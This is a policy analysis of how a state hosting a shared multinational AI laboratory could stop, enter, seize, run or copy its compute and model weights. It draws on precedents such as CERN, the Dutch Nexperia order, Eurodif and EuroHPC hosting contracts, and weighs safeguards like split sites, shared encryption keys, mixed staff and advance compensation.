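*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of middle-sized economies with a few core facilities. It recommends avoiding computers located in non-member states or owned by foreign companies, because outsiders might cut off access, take data or tamper with the models. A member that hosted a core facility could do the same, but the paper does not discuss that risk.

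Some proposals avoid a main site. The International Computing and AI Network, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists as a "CERN for AI", would be a decentralized network pooling computing power, data and talent. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes leaving development to companies with shareholders in many countries, and one of its aims is to lower the risk of expropriation.

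Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories, argues in *The European Commission is playing with words* (Science|Business) that CERN succeeded partly because no single country directly controls it. CERN owes much of this independence to its host agreements with France and Switzerland. Nobody seems to have drafted a similar agreement for an AI laboratory.

### How large such a site would be

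The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of IT power, which covers the computers but not their cooling. That is about five times the 185 megawatts that CERN draws with all its accelerators running.

The laboratory that Juijn and colleagues designed would have 470 megawatts of IT equipment. They add a quarter for cooling and other overheads, which brings the total to nearly 590 megawatts, about three times CERN's peak. At the 80% utilization they assume, the laboratory would use about 4.1 terawatt-hours a year, compared with CERN's 1.3 in 2024. If it were all on one site, the host could apply more pressure through electricity than France can at CERN. A back-up line for the whole site would need about ten times the capacity of CERN's Swiss one.

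If the compute were split equally among five campuses, each would need about 120 megawatts, less than CERN uses, and no single host could stop more than a fifth of the work. However, Juijn and colleagues calculated that even one of these campuses could train models as large as those the leading companies were developing in 2024, so a host that seized one would still have had a useful machine.

Hosts with little advanced computing of their own would gain the most. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the countries that host new AI data centres will shape who controls AI and how people use it. It finds that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana. It also reports that Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major site publicly known to be operating. A shared frontier campus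 in one of those three countries might contain most of the country's advanced computing, while in the United States it would be one large site among several.

### The five powers at three kinds of facility

A government that seized CERN's collider would have a machine with one purpose, but AI chips can do many kinds of work for whoever holds them.

| Power | Collider | Fusion reactor | AI data centre |
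|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Cut the electricity; rival laboratories gain little | Cut the electricity or refuse a permit | Cut the electricity; competitors move ahead |
| Enter | Few secrets to find | Some trade secrets | Access to valuable models and the chance to alter them |
| Hold | A tunnel with no other major use | An unfinished, later radioactive, machine | Chips that the host can use, rent out or sell |
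| Run | Needs specialists from many countries | Needs specialists and the original manufacturers | Needs experienced data-centre staff |
| Copy | Results already public | Members already have licences | Model weights that the partners cannot take back |

A short power cut would do limited damage at an AI laboratory. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they would usually lose only the work done since the last copy. A long stoppage would do more harm than at CERN. Nobody else has a machine like the LHC, so a delay would probably not stop its physicists from getting their results first. An AI laboratory has competitors, and its equipment ages quickly. Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of an AI chip at four years. If €13 billion of superchips stood idle for a year, the owners would lose about €3 billion worth of use.

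Entry also matters more at a data centre, because the host could find and change more there. Abecassis and colleagues warn that a foreign compute provider could insert vulnerabilities or manipulate a model's behaviour. If a host did this and the owners did not notice, every government that relied on the model would be using the altered version. A rule like CERN's, which presumes consent to enter in an emergency, would let the host's fire crews into rooms that contain the model's weights.

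The chips' flexibility benefits their owners, but it would also benefit a host that seized them. Juijn and colleagues reassure funders that if the laboratory failed, it could recover most of its infrastructure spending by renting the computers to companies and academics. A host that seized the computers could rent them to much the same customers, at least among its own companies and universities.

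A host would find it harder to run the site than to hold it, but easier than running the LHC alone. Juijn and colleagues expected the laboratory to employ 3,000 people. They thought so few people had built and run clusters of this size that the head of infrastructure would probably have to come from a large technology company. A host with its own cloud industry would have people with this experience, while a smaller one might have to hire them abroad. Either would find it easier to operate an existing model than to train a better one, because training one takes researchers who are scarce everywhere.

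How much a host would gain by copying a model depends on whether the laboratory keeps it secret. Petropoulos and colleagues propose that the laboratory publish many models openly, and a host would gain nothing by copying these. The laboratory would license riskier models to approved companies and keep the most dangerous on its own computers. A host that copied one of the most dangerous models would gain a great deal, and the other members could not undo the loss.

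The European plan would protect its secrets well against most thieves, but perhaps not against a determined host. Juijn and colleagues would hold the most sensitive work at levels 3 to 4 on a five-level security scale from the American think tank RAND. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading cyber powers, but only level 5 might stop their top-priority ones. A host with a first-rate intelligence service could make the laboratory a top priority, and it would be working on its own territory. Hausenloy and colleagues would keep MAGIC's computers off the internet, which helps against distant hackers but much less against people who can get into the building.

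### The Dutch order against Nexperia

In September 2025 the Dutch government took de facto control of Nexperia without buying or nationalizing it. Nexperia was a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, and carmakers depend on its chips. China's securities regulator had approved its sale to Wingtech for 26.8 billion yuan in 2019, according to LexBlog's *Legal Analysis of the Nexperia Case in the Netherlands* (2026).

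The minister of economic affairs used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no government had used before. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, the minister saw risks to production capacity in Europe that could harm the car, electronics and defence industries. The order could last at most a year. CMS, another law firm, says the ministry feared Nexperia's knowledge and production would move to China. Baker McKenzie notes that the company could ask a court to review the order, but that a review would not suspend it.

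Wingtech then lost control of Nexperia in court as well. In October the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles disputes about how companies are run, suspended the chief executive. It appointed a temporary director with decisive authority and transferred all the shares except one to a trustee. Ministers deny responsibility for these measures and describe them as regular commercial law (Government of the Netherlands, *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg)*, 2025). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) agrees that the chief executive's conduct seemed unrelated to geopolitics, but doubts that the government chose a company in a sensitive sector by coincidence.

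China retaliated by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese affiliates and subcontractors, which assembled and tested its products. The ban led to a chip shortage across the world's car industry. The Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it, and deliveries had partly resumed by December.

On 11 February 2026 the court found valid reasons to doubt how Nexperia had been managed and ordered an investigation, but it did not return the company to Wingtech. According to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the director remained suspended and the trustee kept the shares. Evertiq's *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia governance* (2026) reported that the investigation would probably take several months.

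Wingtech promised to "exhaust all legal means" to regain control, Li (2026) reported in *China's Wingtech voices 'disappointment' over Dutch court ruling in Nexperia case*. The dispute also hurt the company financially. It forecast a loss of 9 to 13.5 billion yuan for 2025 (up to about $2 billion), and a rating agency downgraded its credit, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech's Shares Fall After Chinese Firm Loses Dutch Court Case*. No final settlement is known.

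The case gives the control view considerable support. A government with a good reputation for the rule of law used an old emergency statute to override a foreign owner, and the owner could not get the order suspended in court. But part of the case fits the dependence view, because Dutch officials had no power over the factories in China, and Nexperia could not supply its customers normally without them.

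Nexperia was an ordinary company, with none of CERN's legal protections. An AI laboratory might lack them too, even if governments founded it by treaty. Forethought proposes that the project hire private companies to develop its models. If those companies also owned the chips, a host could use its emergency laws against them without violating the immunity of the organization that hired them.

### Iran's share of a French enrichment plant

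France organized a company called Eurodif to enrich uranium for nuclear power stations. France held 28% of it directly, Italy 25%, and Belgium and Spain 11% each. The remaining 25% belonged to a joint company called Sofidif. Iran owned 40% of Sofidif, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, so its indirect share of Eurodif was 10%.

Iran had also lent $1 billion to the project in 1974, and the shah's government had ordered $180 million of enrichment services. After the 1979 revolution, the new government repudiated its nuclear agreements with France. The French side claimed compensation and asked French courts to freeze the loan repayments it owed Iran until the dispute ended.

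The courts had to decide whether Iran's state immunity protected this money, a question that arose in a ruling of 21 April 1982, reported as *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* (2021). In 1984 France's highest civil court held that a foreign state can lose this immunity if the money belongs to the commercial dealings in dispute. Another issue, in *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif*, was whether an arbitration agreement prevented French courts from freezing funds in the meantime.

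Iran and France settled at the end of 1991. The Arms Control Association reports that Iran received $1.6 billion for its loan and the interest, while French companies received compensation for their losses. Iran also kept its shares, but Eurodif never delivered nuclear fuel to it. By the time of the settlement, Iran wanted enriched uranium under the old contract, and France replied that the contract had expired in 1990.

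This is a weaker test of the control view than Nexperia, because Iran had repudiated the agreements before France froze the money, and France did not confiscate Iran's shares. Still, Iran owned part of the plant for years and received none of its output. A host could likewise leave a partner's votes and shares in an AI laboratory alone while denying it access to the models.

Niger's dispute with the French nuclear company Orano shows how a tribunal can limit what a host does with seized goods. On 23 September 2025, arbitrators ordered Niger not to sell or transfer uranium it had withheld from Orano at the Somaïr mine. According to Orano's *The ICSID Arbitral Tribunal Opposes the Sale by the State of Niger*, Niger had also been detaining the company's local representative since May. Orano is a party to the case, so its account is not neutral.

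Such an order can discourage buyers even if the host ignores it, because a company that bought the uranium might have to defend itself against Orano in another country's courts. Niger has no nuclear power stations, so it has little use for the uranium unless it can sell it. By contrast, a government that seized chips could use them at home from the first day.

### Why seized chips might be worth less than they look

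The best argument against the control view is that a host would get the computers without most of what makes them valuable. Under the European plan, the researchers would work in a different hub from the chips, possibly in another country. If the host blocked access to the chips, the researchers could move to another campus and continue with their copies of the models. CERN's physicists could not do this, because there is no second LHC. The other members might therefore give up less to get a data centre back than to recover a collider. But remote operation also makes a seizure easier, because few of the owners' staff would be on site to notice or object.

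The host would also depend on foreign suppliers. Abecassis and colleagues point out that frontier AI in practice runs on American chips. Without replacements or software updates, the host would have to repair some machines with parts taken from other machines. It could probably keep a shrinking cluster running for a few years.

By then the cluster would be far behind. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the leading cluster will rise from $3 billion in 2025 to $20.6 billion in 2028, though they warn that such projections are unreliable. If they are roughly right, a host that seized the world's leading cluster would, three years later, have one that cost about a seventh as much as the new leader.

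Other governments could keep the host from catching up. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that MAGIC's members restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that break the rules. Forethought proposes excluding such countries from all trade in AI. China's response to the Dutch order suggests that retaliation can also affect industries unrelated to the original dispute.

These threats would deter some hosts much more than others. Singapore could lose its supply of advanced chips and would have little to withhold in return, whereas American companies sell most of those chips. Forethought lists ways allies could pressure Washington, such as refusing to supply chipmaking machines or offering them to China, but these would also hurt the allies' own companies. The dependence view therefore fits a small host better than it fits the United States, where Forethought would put half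 the computers.

Withholding supplies would also put pressure on the host only slowly, and Forethought is worried about what a host might do soon after the laboratory creates AGI. The AGI could do much of the work of the researchers who had left. Abecassis and colleagues expect AI at or above human level to speed up improvements in the rest of the technology, possibly including chips. A government that expected this might accept losing its foreign suppliers in return for a lead of a year or two.

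The limits on a host are weakest if it secretly copies the model's weights. It could then leave the data centre open, keep its place on the board and run the model on chips it had bought legally. The other members would have no reason to retaliate until they found out.

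## Arrangements that could limit a host's custody of AI compute

Governments already share large computers located in one country. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, owns or part-owns machines across Europe, and an organization in the host state operates each of them. The contracts for these machines show what partners have asked of a host so far, though none of the machines would be as tempting to seize as a frontier AI laboratory.

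### EuroHPC machines and their hosts

EuroHPC JU's *Hosting Agreement* (2022), a draft contract for mid-range supercomputers, names GRNET, which runs Greece's research network, as the host. Greece, Cyprus, North Macedonia and Montenegro would share the cost of buying and running the machine with the EU. The EU would pay up to 35% and get a matching share of the computing time, and the four states would divide the rest among themselves.

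The host supplies the building, power, cooling and staff, controls who may enter, and deals with the manufacturer. It also carries out EuroHPC's decisions on access, so the EU's users reach the machine through accounts that the host's staff manage. EuroHPC may audit the host and visit the site with seven days' notice. EuroHPC's share of the machine passes to the host after five years, once the machine has fully depreciated.

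EuroHPC owns its newer AI supercomputers outright, according to the *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 67/2024* (2024), but it still entrusts hosts with operating them. A new host can depart from the standard agreement only if EuroHPC's board approves.

If a host breaks the 2022 terms, EuroHPC sends it two written notices, one after the other, and allows ten days for a reply to each. It can then reduce its payments or claim damages for delay, equal to 20% of the cost of the computing time for each hour of the breach, up to €1 million a year. If the host doesn't fix a serious breach within 60 days, EuroHPC can end the agreement and move the machine elsewhere. The host's total liability is normally capped at the machine's remaining value, but is unlimited if the host acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

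These terms deal better with a host that performs badly than with one that has decided to keep the machine. Termination takes effect only when the computer has left the host's premises, and the host would have to let the movers in. The contract also binds GRNET but not the Greek government. If ministers ordered GRNET to lock out foreign users, GRNET might argue that the order was force majeure, an event beyond its control that excuses a breach.

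EuroHPC has better access to a court than CERN. Disputes go to the EU's General Court and, on appeal, to the Court of Justice, and both courts can issue interim orders. A member state that defied them over one computer would endanger its standing in the EU. This is the strongest case for the dependence view, but it relies on a union that covers far more than computing, and a laboratory that included the United States or Japan would have no equivalent.

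### The planned AI gigafactories

The EU also plans AI gigafactories, which are much larger data centres for training and running AI models. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) invite bids for four medium-sized gigafactories and three large ones. Once complete, a medium-sized gigafactory must have computing power equal to at least 75,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and a large one at least 100,000. The minimum power capacity is 120 megawatts for a medium-sized gigafactory and 150 for a large one, somewhat less than CERN draws at its peak.

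None of the planned AI gigafactories exists yet. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), bidding for the large sites closed on 3 December 2026, and the deadline for the medium sites is now 4 February 2027. EuroHPC extended the medium-site deadline to give governments time to complete their budgets. Agence Europe expected the first awards in early 2027, with each site starting work within 18 months of signing its contract.

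*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) allows the EU either to pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment and own that part of it, or to buy computing time of the same value. One or more states must at least match its contribution. The current tender uses the second method, so private consortia will own the chips and public authorities will pay for computing time over five years. Governments that pay as they go can stop paying if a host cuts them off, so they have less to lose, but they would have no machines to reclaim.

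Most national funding for the gigafactories will probably be spent in the country that provides it. According to EuroHPC JU's answers to applicants, a state's funding commitment lapses if no gigafactory is selected on its territory, though the state may choose to support one elsewhere. A government that pays mainly for a site on its own territory has little reason to worry about another host state.

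The gigafactory rules guard mainly against governments outside the EU. Every site must be in a member state, and a legal entity under European control must lead each consortium. The facility's own data must stay in the EU, and its core operations must be subject to EU or member-state jurisdiction. These rules make sense if the main danger is an American court order, but they treat the host's jurisdiction as a protection rather than a risk.

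Each gigafactory will also have a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the states that fund it. The consortium needs this body's approval to change the site's ownership or strategic purpose, or to move critical assets out of the EU. The body could not stop a host government from cutting the electricity or sending in the police. The hosting agreement could add protections, but states had to consider their commitments before they knew its terms. According to a January 2026 statement published by the Council of the European Union (2026), they had not seen the draft and needed time to check that it included their security requirements.

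### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

A data embassy is a set of servers that one state keeps in another under protections like those of a diplomatic mission. Estonia tested a commercial cloud with Microsoft in 2014 but wanted more control, according to Euronews (2019). It chose a data centre in Luxembourg instead and was paying €200,000 to €300,000 a year for it. Monaco opened its own data embassy in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to Luxembourg.public.lu's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

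The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017) contains the Estonian treaty, signed on 20 June 2017, and the Luxembourg government's explanation of it. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's approval, except in a fire or similar emergency. They may not search or seize the equipment. The data have the status of Estonian state archives, and Luxembourg must guard the premises as well as it guards its own.

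Either state can end the treaty with two years' notice. Luxembourg must then hand the data and equipment only to Estonia's authorized representative. If nobody can identify one, Luxembourg must protect them as it does its own archives until it can pass them to a legal representative of Estonia. The negotiators were presumably thinking of a foreign occupation of Estonia.

On paper, Estonia has better protection than CERN has in Switzerland. Estonia's treaty has no general exception for the host's national security. Arbitration awards are final, and the president of the International Court of Justice can appoint an arbitrator if one side refuses to.

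Siim Sikkut, then Estonia's chief information officer, told Euronews that the country's data centre in Luxembourg was "our territory, our jurisdiction". But Luxembourg says the data centre is not legally an embassy and that the treaty gives no immunity to people. A technician who looks after the servers could therefore be arrested on the way to work.

Luxembourg provides the data centre, so it could physically cut the power or the network connection despite the treaty. It could also take the disks, but it could not read them if Estonia had encrypted them and kept the keys. Nothing suggests that Luxembourg has tried any of this or has a reason to want Estonian records. No serious dispute appears to have tested the arrangement, so it supports the treaty view only weakly.

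A data embassy would suit an AI laboratory's backups better than its working computers, because stored files can stay encrypted for years, while a model's weights normally have to be decrypted for it to run.

### Splitting the computers between states

Spreading the computers across several states limits what any one host can hold and run. CERN's LHC ring is similarly split between France and Switzerland, and ITER's members divided the manufacture of the reactor's components among their factories. An AI consortium could aim to give each host too few chips to train a frontier model alone.

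Splitting the compute between countries would cost more, because each site needs its own buildings, engineers and guards. It would also slow training, because chips working on the same model must keep exchanging results, and links between countries carry much less data than the cables inside a building. Developers can let each site work alone for longer between exchanges, but the model may then learn less from the same amount of computing.

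The EU's gigafactory rules let a project have sites in several countries without requiring a balance between them. At least one site must reach full scale by itself, and the smaller ones can serve as backups or share the workload. This is convenient for users, but it gives at least one host a complete facility.

Splitting the compute among host states can also give more states the power to stop the work. If a training run needs every site, any one host can halt it, just as either France or Switzerland could block the FCC by refusing its part of the ring. A laboratory designed to keep working after losing any one site would be safer.

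A determined host could add its own chips to those it seized. It could also wait, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. A site too small to train today's frontier model may be large enough to train a similar one in a few years.

### Shared keys and mixed staff

Encryption is the main defence against copying. The members could encrypt the stored weights and divide the key so that unlocking them requires, for example, any two of three members. In the standard method, called secret sharing, the key can be pictured as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each member receives a different point on the line. Any two members can combine their points to draw the line and find the key, but a single member learns nothing about the key because lines through one point can cross the axis at any height.

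The closest model for keeping secrets from a host is Forethought's proposal to give each founding member a part of the AI model's encrypted weights. CERN offers no precedent, because it publishes its results. ITER's rules on trade secrets rely on promises of confidentiality, which a host could break.

Shared keys cost little, but they could delay work if a keyholder was slow to respond when the laboratory needed to unlock the weights. Two members could also keep the third from using the model by refusing to unlock it. Requiring all three members to agree would protect the weights better but would give each member a veto.

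Shared keys protect backups and files in transit better than they protect a running model, because the model has to be decrypted to run. Some chips can keep data encrypted in memory and release it only to approved software, but a host that controls the building can work on the hardware for as long as it likes or recruit an employee who has access. Shared keys also give no protection to a copy that the host has already decrypted.

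A mixed-nationality staff would make secret copying harder. The laboratory could require two people from different states to be present whenever anyone opened a server or used a key. If the foreign engineers left after a seizure, the host would also have more trouble running the site. CERN has tried to keep any one nationality below 25% of a department, which is a partial precedent, though it did this for balance rather than security.

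Such a staff would cost more, because the laboratory would have to pay people to move and would take longer to fill posts. EuroHPC makes the host solely responsible for the people who operate its machines. For the gigafactories, staff of the hosting organization or the consortium's lead member must do the critical work, and must do it in the EU.

Foreign engineers would probably be more useful for alerting their governments than for obstructing the host. The host could refuse them residence permits or order them to leave, then hire replacements from its own cloud companies, but the engineers would at least know that something was wrong and could report it.

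### Electricity, regulators and compensation

A second electricity supply can keep AI compute running if the first fails, but it offers less protection against a host that wants to shut the compute down. CERN has a small back-up supply from Switzerland because it lies on the border. If an AI campus were deep inside the host country, a line from a neighbour would have to cross the host's territory, where the host could disconnect it. The host could also block fuel deliveries to generators on the site.

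A full second power connection for a 150-megawatt campus would also be expensive and could take years to build. Installing enough batteries to save the latest version of the model, send an encrypted copy to another site and shut down safely would be cheaper. The batteries would not keep the laboratory running, but they would reduce the losses from a sudden power cut. EuroHPC already requires backup power for critical systems, including storage.

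Partners might want to leave a host the power to halt work for safety reasons, since someone should be able to stop a dangerous training run. They could limit this power by agreeing on the permitted grounds, requiring the regulator to give written reasons by a deadline, and letting independent experts review those reasons. ASN's letter to ITER is a precedent for giving reasons, and CERN's safety agreement is a precedent for outside review.

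Reviews take time, and a wait as long as ITER's would use up about a quarter of an AI chip's life. A determined host could also pass a new law or cite national security, as both of CERN's hosts reserved the right to do. Agreed grounds for a shutdown would make an abuse easier to recognize but would not get the computers running again.

Compensation agreed in advance makes it more expensive for a host to shut down or seize a site. Europe and Japan agreed on what the host of ITER would owe before they chose the host, and an AI consortium could likewise agree in advance on what a host would owe for a breach.

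EuroHPC's €1 million annual cap on damages for delay would be far too low. A host that left half of the superchips in the plan by Juijn and colleagues idle for a year would waste computing time worth about €1.6 billion. The host would need to deposit a similar sum outside its territory, because otherwise it could refuse to pay. It would lose the use of that money, so it would probably want to contribute less to the laboratory.

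A large deposit might deter a government that was using the site to win a smaller concession, but it would be less likely to deter one that expected the model to give it a decisive lead over other countries.

### A consortium of three states

Suppose states A, B and C share a laboratory with 150,000 H100-equivalent chips, of which A hosts 50%, B 30% and C 20%. A's 75,000 chips would just meet the EU's minimum for a full-scale gigafactory, while B's and C's sites would fall below it.

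A training run takes 100 days on the whole network. The table shows how long the same run would take if one state withdrew and kept its chips. It assumes that the work divides perfectly between sites, so partners at two sites would take longer in practice.

| State that withdraws | Capacity left to the other two | Time for the other two | Time for the withdrawing state alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 200 days | 200 days |
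| B | 70% | 143 days | 333 days |
| C | 80% | 125 days | 500 days |

If B or C withdraws, the remaining partners can work much faster than the state that left. If A withdraws, B and C have no advantage in chips over A, and they have to coordinate two sites while A works at one. Under the EU's rules, B and C's remaining compute would not count as a gigafactory, because neither site would be large enough.

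Larger training runs would not solve this. A run that needs more than half of the network is too large for A, but also for B and C together. Each state must host less than half if any two are to be able to continue without the third and none is to be able to do the work alone. With shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, for example, any two states could complete a run that needs half of the network, but no state could do so alone.

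None of this divides the model. At one byte per weight, its trillion weights make a one-terabyte file, which fits on a single disk. If C copies that file, it has the entire model rather than a fifth of it. C's 30,000 chips might be too few to train the next frontier model quickly, but they would be more than enough to run this one.

Splitting the compute may even make the model easier to copy. When distant sites train a model together, each usually keeps a full copy and exchanges updates with the others, so there are three places to steal it from instead of one. The consortium could put different parts of the model in different states, but the chips would then have to wait for data from abroad at every training step. Partners who mainly fear losing the chips should spread them out, while those who mainly fear copying should keep the readable weights at as few sites as possible.
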